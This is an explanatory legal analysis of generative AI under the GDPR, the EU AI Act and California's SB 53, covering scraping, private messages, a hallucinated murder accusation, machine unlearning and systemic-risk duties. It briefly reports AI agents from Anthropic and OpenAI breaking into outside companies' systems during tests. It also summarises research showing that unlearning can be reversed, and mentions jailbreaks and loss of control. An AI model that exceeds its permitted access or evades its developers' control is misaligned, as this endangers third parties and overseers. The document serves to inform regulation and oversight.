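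The court's solution for special category data is the most doubtful part of its ruling. It turns a ban into something close to a right to object, which a man cannot use if he does not know that his sister has written about his depression. The EDPB's draft now requires more, obliging developers to filter in advance and to delete what they find without waiting for a request. The consumer association could not appeal further in the interim proceedings, and the Cologne court referred no questions to the CJEU. The ruling therefore does not settle the law, even in Germany, though it gives developers a precedent for relying on legitimate interest.

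### What the EU and UK regulators expect

The EDPB's scraping guidelines cover only private organisations that take data from outside sources to train generative AI. They do not cover a company's use of its own users' data, such as Meta's training on Facebook posts, although the GDPR also applies to that use.

Under the guidelines, a developer that hires another firm to scrape data on its instructions is generally the controller, and the firm may be only a processor. If the developer buys a dataset that another party has already scraped for its own purposes, each is normally responsible for its own processing, so the buyer must establish its own legal basis. If the two decide together what to collect and why, they are jointly responsible.

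Developers must also inform people whose data they use, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB illustrates the exception with a developer that collects twenty years of posts from social media and forums, without direct identifiers. This developer must publish the required information on its website but does not have to contact each author. By contrast, a developer that fine-tunes a model on recent discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people, whose names and email addresses it holds, must inform each of them. A developer that cannot list all its sources must list as many as it can and explain what is missing.

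The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB, and the final version may differ.

The UK has its own version of the GDPR and its own regulator, the Information Commission. On 8 October 2026 the Commission published expectations for developers of generative AI, together with data protection commitments it had obtained from the largest providers. Jameson lists the five topics covered: transparency, the lawful basis for processing, people's rights, whether models contain personal data, and special category data. The Commission also asked for evidence on AI agents.

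Jameson judges that the two regulators broadly agree but differ in practical detail, in the documentation they require and in their treatment of special category data. The EDPB has set out general rules for national authorities to apply, and covers the subject in several documents, with separate guidance on anonymisation. The Information Commission covers these topics in one set of expectations, and negotiated changes with individual companies at the same time. A developer that operates in both markets therefore cannot assume that an assessment written for one regulator will satisfy the other. It needs to take most care with special category data, which Jameson calls "a known problem without a solution". The EDPB's four conditions for such data rest on its reading of *GC and Others*.

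### Private messages

All of this concerns text that is more or less public. Private messages became an issue when companies began to offer AI agents that users can connect to their email and direct messages. An agent with this access can read years of correspondence to answer a question or book a trip, and the company can keep what the agent read and train on it.

Several large technology companies had planned to train AI on private communications, according to the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Commission leads the supervision of many global technology companies in the EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It did not name the companies that had planned the training, but said they committed not to do it after what it describes as extensive engagement.

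The Data Protection Commission holds that training on private communications seriously intrudes on people's private space and does not comply with the GDPR. It is particularly concerned about the other people in the conversation. If the nurse has connected an agent to her inbox and her brother writes to her about his treatment, her consent would not cover his data. He probably does not know that the agent exists, and he has had no chance to refuse.

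The Commission did not set out its legal reasoning, but legitimate interest would be hard to defend here. Few people expect a private message to become training data, and the messages contain the kind of information that weighs most heavily in the balancing test. The features that helped Meta in Cologne are also missing, because the text was never public and an opt-out offered to the account holder would not reach her correspondents.

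The companies' commitments cover only training. An agent may still read messages to carry out a task for its user, and the Data Protection Commission is still assessing the data protection issues that such agents raise. It has obtained commitments from several companies not to train on special category data, such as health records in an app connected to an agent, and talks are continuing. It maintains that companies may use such data for training only if they fully comply with the GDPR. It also reminded the public of the right to opt out of AI training, which implies that some training on users' data will continue.

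So far, the companies have made these promises without a formal decision. The Data Protection Commission has said it will make sure the companies keep them and will take further regulatory action if necessary. The companies made them before the planned training began, which matters because the messages are hard to remove from a model afterwards. But without a published decision, other companies and the courts have no detailed reasoning to work from, and the public cannot tell which services the promises cover.

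### The proposed reform of the GDPR

The EU may soon add a rule on AI training to the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It included a new Article 88c, under which a controller could rely on legitimate interests, within the meaning of Article 6, for processing necessary for its interests in developing and operating AI.

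The member states changed their position several times. A compromise text of February 2026 kept the article. The EDPB and the EDPS supported it that month, provided it came with safeguards, but in April the states opposed it, Agence Europe (2026) reported. In May the Council presidency moved it to a recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles of an EU law. Germany and Poland then led a minority that blocked the whole file at the end of June, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* (2026), a statement from a network of digital rights groups. Ireland took over the presidency in July and restored the provision in September as Article 88bis, as European Law Blog recounts. On 21 October the Council adopted it as part of its negotiating position.

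Commentators disagree about what the article does. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement published two days after the vote, says it would make using personal data for AI automatically lawful, because companies would be assumed to have an overriding legitimate interest. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* (2026) reports that the approved text lets companies rely on legitimate interest, but that the text also specifies that developing or operating an AI system is not a legitimate interest in itself. A company would still have to explain why it needs the data, what alternatives it considered and how it assessed the effects on people.

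The wording supports the second reading. In the September version, quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), processing for AI "may be carried out for a legitimate interest", and must be "in accordance with Article 6(1)(f)". This lets companies use an existing legal basis, which includes the necessity and balancing tests. It does not presume that the company's interest prevails. The company in the example would still have to justify scraping the nurse's posts, and training on private messages would probably fail those tests.

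Critics have stronger arguments than the claim that training would be automatically lawful. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that a special rule for AI could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. European Law Blog argues in more detail that if the legislature names AI development as an interest companies may pursue under this basis, regulators may examine that interest less closely and then apply the other two tests more leniently. The blog considers the Council's version milder than the Commission's but still open to this problem. A clarification that AI development is not enough by itself would also carry less weight in a recital than in an article, and according to the blog, the most useful clarification in the 2 October draft was in a recital.

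The article is also broad, covering both the development and the "operation" of AI. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Omnibus defines "operation". According to European Law Blog, it includes the prompts that users type and the information about other people in them, which raise different risks from training data. The Council also added the interests of third parties, so a platform could invoke the article when it licenses its users' posts to a developer. The Paypers reports Schrems's argument that companies could even use the article for personalised advertising that is now unlawful without consent, provided they used AI for it. His conclusion does not follow if the balancing test still applies in full, but his argument shows why a rule is hard to limit when it is tied to a technology instead of a purpose.

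The Council's version gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to the use of one's data for AI. According to TecnoAndroid, the Council instead refers to the existing right in Article 21, which lets a company refuse if it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. noyb is right that this reference adds nothing, since Article 21 applies anyway.

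A separate amendment, Article 9(2)(k), would create an exception for special category data that appears incidentally in AI training, such as the mention of the brother's depression in a scraped post. This could matter more in practice than Article 88bis, because developers can already rely on legitimate interest, but Article 9 has no exception that suits them. The Society for Computers & Law (2026) reports that the Council kept the proposal and added safeguards. According to European Law Blog, the exception excludes data that an AI system receives directly while in use, so it would not cover a health record that a user shows to a chatbot.

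Supporters see the reform mainly as a gain in legal certainty. The Commission presents Article 88c as a clarification, and the EDPB had already accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can be a lawful basis for AI development. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, expects the package to cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommends adopting both Article 88c and the exception for special category data, and criticizes leaving the interpretation of the GDPR to the EDPB.

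The argument that a GDPR article would provide certainty is partly right, since it would stop a national authority from ruling out legitimate interest for AI altogether. But developers still wouldn't know whether their own training passes the balancing test, and most of the uncertainty is about that test. The exception to Article 9 would remove a more serious legal obstacle, but it would weaken protection for people who never chose to publish anything about their health or beliefs.

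The Council's position is not law, and negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has adopted its own position, which it had not done by late October 2026. According to noyb's account in The Paypers, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, the centre-left has defended the current law, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Until the two institutions agree on a text, developers must comply with the GDPR as it stands, including its ban on processing special category data.

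## Correcting or deleting what a model says about a person

A chatbot can invent crimes about a real person even if its developer had a sound legal basis for training it. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in December 2020, had tried to murder a third, and had received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also said that he had three sons and that Trondheim was his home town, which is true according to the complaint noyb filed for him on 20 March 2025.

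Nobody outside the case has confirmed how often ChatGPT gave this answer. The Decoder, a technology news site, could not reproduce the answer in ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noted that Holmen's earlier prompts might have influenced it. noyb replied that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was switched off. It also said that other accounts could obtain the same answer, but shared no evidence of this. It is hard to verify that a company has removed a falsehood that appears only some of the time.

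### The request and the one-month deadline

Holmen first wrote to OpenAI. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a company must tell the person, without undue delay and within one month, what it has done about a request. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If it refuses the request, it must explain why within one month and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court.

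The company cannot charge for handling a request unless it is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Oppenhoff's *IT & Data Law Newsletter* (2026) reports that the CJEU ruled on abusive access requests in *Brillen Rottler* in March 2026. However, a man who asks why a chatbot generated a claim that he is a murderer has an obvious reason for his request.

OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply. Such a reply meets the deadline if sent promptly, but it hardly satisfies Article 12 if it leaves out what the company has done about the particular request. After noyb publicised the case, OpenAI pointed to its Privacy Center, where people can ask for corrections and deletions, and said it was still reviewing Holmen's case, The Decoder reported.

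### Two complaints that ended up in Dublin

noyb had already filed a complaint about a milder error. ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. It also disclosed nothing about the data it held on him, its sources or its recipients, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024).

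Schrems complained in Austria in April 2024. The Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May, and in June OpenAI answered the access request, though noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the authority concluded that it did not have sole jurisdiction. OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland, so the complaint went to the Data Protection Commission there. It reached a complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026.

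noyb tried to keep Holmen's complaint in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not an EU member. It argued that OpenAI's American company makes the decisions about the model and that the Dublin office employs mostly sales staff. The argument failed. By 30 June 2025 the Irish authority had taken over as lead regulator, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing it.

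The complaint asks for an order to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also requests a temporary restriction on processing his data during the investigation, and suggests a fine. It relies only on the accuracy principle in Article 5, although the GDPR also gives Holmen rights that he can invoke directly against the company.

### What a developer can do about each right

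Article 15 gives a person the right of access to a copy of their data and to information about why it is processed, who receives it and, where available, where it came from. A developer can search for a name in its account records, stored conversations and any training data it has kept. It can also question the model and report the answers, but it cannot list everything the weights contain about someone. noyb argues that a company can at least keep records of the training data it used. This is reasonable, since searching even a huge archive for a name is an ordinary computing task, although the results may include other people with the same name. In Holmen's case, a search would probably find no text accusing him of anything.

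Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, points out that correcting one answer does not correct the next, because the model writes a new text for every question. A developer can fine-tune the model on accurate answers, which makes the false one less likely but cannot rule it out for every phrasing of the question. The developer can also let the chatbot search the web before answering. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb acknowledges that OpenAI introduced web search after Holmen's query and that ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer. However, noyb is still concerned that the false information may remain in the model.

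The right to erasure in Article 17 applies, for example, if a company processed data unlawfully or no longer needs it. It does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. The developer can easily delete a stored conversation or drop a person's data before the next training run. Removing the data's influence from a finished model is far more difficult. G'sell (2025) writes in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* that in practice it would mean discarding the model and training a new one without the data. No company will do that for each request, so people have to wait for the next model.

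In the meantime, the developer can filter the output. OpenAI told Schrems that it could block his date of birth only by blocking all information about him, and argued that this would unjustifiably restrict public access to information about a public figure. That argument would be much weaker for Holmen, who holds no public office. But a filter that matches only his name would also block answers about anyone else with that name, and would miss answers that describe him without naming him.

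Someone who objects under Article 21 has to give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can still refuse if it has compelling grounds of its own or needs the data for legal claims. An objection is most effective before training, when the developer can leave the data out. After training, the developer has only the same options as for an erasure request.

Regulators can obtain changes from a developer without ordering it to retrain a model, as a Canadian investigation shows. In May 2026 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that OpenAI had violated privacy laws in developing ChatGPT. Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws* reports that Canadians had faced obstacles to accessing, correcting and deleting their information. OpenAI has since retired the models concerned and now uses a tool that masks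 names, phone numbers and other personal information in its training data, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. OpenAI also promised to explain better how users can challenge inaccurate answers. The federal commissioner declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved".

Cleaner training data protects people whose real details a model might repeat, but it does little for Holmen. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a hallucination is new content, not a copy of incorrect training data. OpenAI could delete every text that mentions Holmen without removing the story of the murders, because probably no text ever contained it.

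### Does unlearning remove information or hide it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Typically, the developer trains the model further to make the unwanted text less probable, while also training it on other text to preserve its general performance. The developer first has to find the relevant data, which G’sell considers particularly difficult in large datasets.

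A model that no longer answers a question may still contain the answer. To find out, researchers alter the unlearned model slightly and check whether the information comes back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. The fine-tuning had not supplied the second group of facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

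Two studies from 2025 undid unlearning with even less effort. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights to fewer digits, as companies routinely do to run models on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general performance, models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before rounding and 83% after it. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely reversed it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Zora Che and colleagues, found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods, which were tested on hazardous knowledge.

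*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Bruce Lee and colleagues, reports more encouraging results. The team copied an unlearned model, partly randomised the copy's weights, and trained it on the original's output. The copy learned the desired behaviour without the hidden knowledge. In small-scale tests with artificial language and arithmetic tasks, it resisted attempts to recover that knowledge as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, but the method needed 60% to 80% of the computing power of retraining. A developer might therefore process many deletion requests together, but not one at a time.

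These results suggest that the methods that need less computation mostly hide information. Hiding it can still protect someone if the developer keeps the weights private, because ordinary users can't round or fine-tune them, but it gives little protection once the developer publishes them.

Unlearning also requires something to remove, so it is much better suited to a real phone number that the model has memorised than to a murder that ChatGPT made up. Fine-tuning, web search and filters are more useful against made-up claims, though they don't guarantee that a claim will never return.

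### Whether a warning is enough

The accuracy principle requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that is inaccurate given the purposes for which it is processed. ChatGPT displays a notice that it "can make mistakes" and that users should check important information. noyb argues that a company cannot escape a legal duty by announcing that it does not comply. It also argues that hiding false data from users is not enough if the company still processes the data internally.

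The best argument for OpenAI is based on the purpose of the processing. G'sell quotes a May 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT task force, which accepted that this purpose is to train ChatGPT, "not necessarily to provide factually accurate information". If users know that they are getting probable text, an error matters less than it would in a credit file. G'sell also argues that compliance appears unattainable, because developers can neither prevent all inaccuracies nor systematically correct them afterwards.

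The EDPB task force (2024) nevertheless concluded that transparency measures such as warnings help but do not satisfy the accuracy principle by themselves. It observed that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers about people as factually accurate. G'sell also treats the duty as stricter than it is. The GDPR requires reasonable steps, not a model that never errs, so a regulator can ask whether OpenAI should have introduced web search sooner, or blocked the answer about Holmen as soon as he reported it.

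noyb goes too far in the other direction when it argues that a system unable to produce accurate results cannot be used to generate data about individuals. Read strictly, that would stop chatbots from answering almost any question about a living person, including the many that they answer correctly.

### Whether a probable sequence of words is about anyone

A more radical defence is that the output is not personal data at all, because a program that only strings together probable words makes no statement about Holmen that could be corrected. Jansen treats this as the harder question and suggests that the answer depends on whether the output appears fictional or factual.

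Holmen's case is fairly easy to decide under that test. He asked a factual question and received what looked like a summary of news reports that gave his full name, his home town and the correct number of sons. If a user had asked for a crime story with a murderer of that name, the same sentences might not count as information about him. Ruschemeier would not need the test here, because she counts false output about a real person as personal data.

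The test sensibly depends on how a reader would understand the text rather than how software produced it. Holmen fears that someone might read the answer and believe it, which can happen even if the software uses probabilities to choose the words.

### A proposal to limit these rights

As part of the GDPR reform, Germany has proposed waiving some of these rights where compliance would take disproportionate effort. noyb, which published German comments on the reform in September 2026, calls them a proposal for "massive liberalization".

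The proposal responds to a real problem, since one deletion request cannot reasonably oblige a company to rebuild a model that millions of people use. But the effort required to meet a request depends partly on the developer's choices. A company that kept no record of its sources would find every request burdensome, and could benefit from its poor documentation. Holmen might lose the right to have the weights changed, but he should still be able to demand a filter, which takes little effort to install.

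The reform's draft exception for special category data contains a more precise version of the same idea. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) contains the text on which Germany commented in March 2026. A developer that finds such data would have to remove it, but if that meant re-engineering the model, the developer could instead prevent the model from using the data in its output or disclosing it to others. The exception would thus accept hiding the data as a substitute for removing it, but would still oblige the developer to protect the person, whereas a general waiver without such a condition could leave people without protection.

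### Defamation law

Someone in Holmen's position might also sue for defamation. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it falsely said that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and how quickly the journalist found that the output was wrong. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he could not recover damages. He had conceded that he suffered no actual harm.

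Holmen would face a further obstacle in a defamation claim, because defamation generally requires that someone other than the victim receives the statement, and he put the question to ChatGPT himself. Under the GDPR, he can demand a correction without proving that anyone else read the statement, that OpenAI was at fault, or that he suffered a loss. A warning that the output may be wrong also protects OpenAI much less under the GDPR than it did in the Georgia case.

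Courts elsewhere may be less forgiving than the one in Georgia. Oppenhoff reports that a Munich regional court has treated "AI overviews", the summaries that appear above search results, as the search engine's own content. A company whose summaries are treated this way cannot easily argue that it only passes on what others have published.

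## Deciding whether safety regulation covers a developer, and what it then requires

Under safety regulation, whether a developer has any duties concerning severe risks depends largely on how much computing power it used to train its model. The AI Act and California's SB 53 set different thresholds, so a developer can have extensive duties in Europe and none in California for the same model. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's rights under the GDPR, by contrast, do not depend on how much computing power OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

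### Counting training operations

Both laws measure a model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Exceptions include models that can only transcribe speech, however many operations their training took.

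The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which classes it as having systemic risk. The 2026 amendments left this threshold unchanged, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times as many, and defines them as "frontier models".

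A developer can estimate the figure in advance. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the weights) multiplied by the amount of training data. For language models, a common rule of thumb is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

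6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold but only 36% of California's. A model of this size would pass the EU threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

SB 53 counts the compute used for initial training and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good results) and other material changes, so a model can cross California's threshold later without gaining any parameters. The European Commission likewise treats everything the provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If another company modifies the model, the Commission normally regards that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. In the example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations,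 far more than a company would need to adapt a model for customer support.

SB 53 also has a revenue test. Any company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" with a few basic duties. Most of the law's other duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up below that threshold could train a very large model with its investors' money and avoid most of SB 53. The AI Act has no revenue threshold, although the Code of Practice lets small and medium-sized companies report in less detail.

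### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well before they train a large model, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main run begins. The developer in the example could make this estimate once it had chosen the size of the model and the dataset, so it might have to give notice before it starts training.

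The provider can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, but it has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model with good filters still poses systemic risks. It counts the filters towards the provider's duty to reduce those risks.

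This procedure may matter more as models improve. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Commission does not treat that level as fixed. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations could be among the most advanced at release and far behind two years later.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but needs new reasons.

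A provider comes under these rules, wherever it is based, if it places a model on the EU market, whether as a download, through a chatbot or through an interface for other companies' software. Purely internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU, though the Act exempts models used only for research before release. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

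### The two definitions

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, in the text reproduced by AGORA, defines systemic risk by three elements:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Those effects can be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
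- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning that it can spread through the products that other companies build on the model.

Unlike the Act, SB 53 sets a number of victims and an amount of damage. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. An earlier draft described by the California State Assembly set the number of people at 100.

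The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

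| Case | Systemic risk under the AI Act | Catastrophic risk under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot calls a named man a murderer | No: the harm falls on one man, and less advanced models also invent facts | No: it involves neither the listed conduct nor harm of the required size |
| A company trains on private messages | Probably not: it may affect many people's fundamental rights, but the intrusion does not depend on advanced capabilities | No: it involves neither the listed conduct nor harm of the required size |
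| A chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm | Not as a single case, but possibly as part of a pattern affecting many users | No: one teenager's injury is far below the threshold |
| AI agents break into another company's systems | Yes, if the danger comes from advanced hacking ability or loss of control and can spread at scale | Only if there is a foreseeable risk of an attack that exceeds the casualty or damage figure |

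The AI Act could cover a case like the teenager's more easily than SB 53 could. If a model became unusually good at influencing vulnerable people, and many companies built it into their products, its provider would have to consider the effect on public health. SB 53 might not cover the harm even if there were many victims, because the harm has to come from a single incident. If sixty young people hurt themselves after separate conversations, that would probably count as sixty incidents.

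In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, days after OpenAI had disclosed an attack by one of its agents. Both companies had informed the Commission before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Break-ins like these fit SB 53's description of a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, but they would have to cause far greater harm to count as a catastrophe. They can still be relevant to a developer's risk assessment, because a company whose agents have already broken into another company's network can hardly call a more destructive attack unforeseeable.

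### Whether capability is the right test

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the AI Act ties systemic risk too closely to the most advanced models. The concept comes from finance, where it concerns how failures spread between institutions, not the properties of any one of them. By analogy, a modest model that many banks or hospitals depend on could do more damage than a powerful one that few people use.

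The definition's scope depends largely on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading, but conclude that the law requires the most advanced models to make the risk significantly greater. A risk that is equally high in older models does not count, however high it is. This is an intermediate reading. Almost nothing would qualify if the type of risk had to be absent from all other models, since older models can also help with hacking or disinformation. But the definition would cover nearly every harm that language models cause if the most advanced models only needed to have the relevant capability, such as writing text.

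If newer models falsely accuse people of crimes less often than older ones, the problem is not specific to advanced capabilities and so falls outside the definition of systemic risk, no matter how many people it affects. A more serious example in the paper is image models that are well behind the most advanced but are still used to create fake nude pictures of real women. The 2026 amendments ban systems made for that purpose, but the definition still does not cover these models.

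Hacker and colleagues also criticise the requirement that a risk have an impact on the "Union market". A narrow reading could exclude discrimination or damage to democratic debate that has no clear economic effect. They propose a broader reading that treats fundamental rights as part of the legal order on which the market depends. That reading seems right because Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights, but a provider that wanted to narrow its risk assessment could argue against it.

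Compute is a practical threshold because it is a single number that a company can calculate before training. It also spares most small developers the cost of testing for dangers that their models probably can't cause. The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability but considers it the most suitable one at present. The legislators planned for the threshold to change, and *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve and for adding capability benchmarks.

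Some harms also depend on a model's capability in a way that discrimination and invented facts do not. A model can help someone make a biological weapon only if it can provide information the person couldn't easily find elsewhere, and protecting its weights from theft is pointless if anyone can download a better model.

Hacker and colleagues accept the practical reasons for a threshold. They propose defining systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and stating separately which developers have the heavier duties. This would be clearer than the present text, which makes a decision about whom to regulate look like a claim about where danger can come from. By itself, it would not help people harmed by smaller models, because developers below the threshold would still have no duty to assess systemic risk.

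The present definition could also let a model leave the class as soon as others overtake it, even though its users and its dangers have not changed. The fixed threshold limits this problem, because a model trained with more than 10^25 operations stays in the class until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments for removing it.

### Duties under Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. They must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The summary might help someone find out whether a developer used a particular website, but it does not list the people named on that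 site.

Providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, with a similar exemption for open-source models.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The duty to assess and reduce risk covers development, release and use, and the Commission expects providers to carry it out continuously.

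The article does not specify which tests are sufficient or how much risk is too much. Providers can rely on the Code of Practice until there is a harmonised European standard. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for meeting Article 55. A company that signs the code must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must assess the framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if a serious incident suggests that the framework is inadequate.

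For each model, the company first identifies risks. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

Suppose the company is about to release an AI agent that is good at finding security flaws. The company writes scenarios of possible harm, such as one in which the agent leaves a test environment and enters an outside company's server. It then gathers evidence from past incidents, expert interviews and its own evaluations, including open-ended ones that let testers notice behaviour they did not expect. It uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

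The company also defines measurable tiers of risk based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For hacking, one tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The company has to state what safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It must leave a safety margin when judging whether the risk is acceptable, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities and attackers can get around safeguards.

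If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. It has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model if necessary, and repeat the assessment. Safeguards could include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask for, or giving access only to vetted customers at first. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions.

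Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a report that justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The report must include the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show the regulator only reassuring samples.

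The Code also provides for outside assessment. The report must include any available findings from independent evaluators who took part in testing. After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The company sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, but it cannot retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

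The main weakness is that the company defines its own tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable, although it has to defend that decision to a regulator that can see the evidence. Hacker and colleagues identify another gap. The Code lists risks to fundamental rights among its general types of risk, but not among the four that every provider must assess, although one of those four, harmful manipulation, overlaps with them to a limited extent. Whether a company examines large-scale discrimination or false statements about people therefore depends on its own process for identifying further risks.

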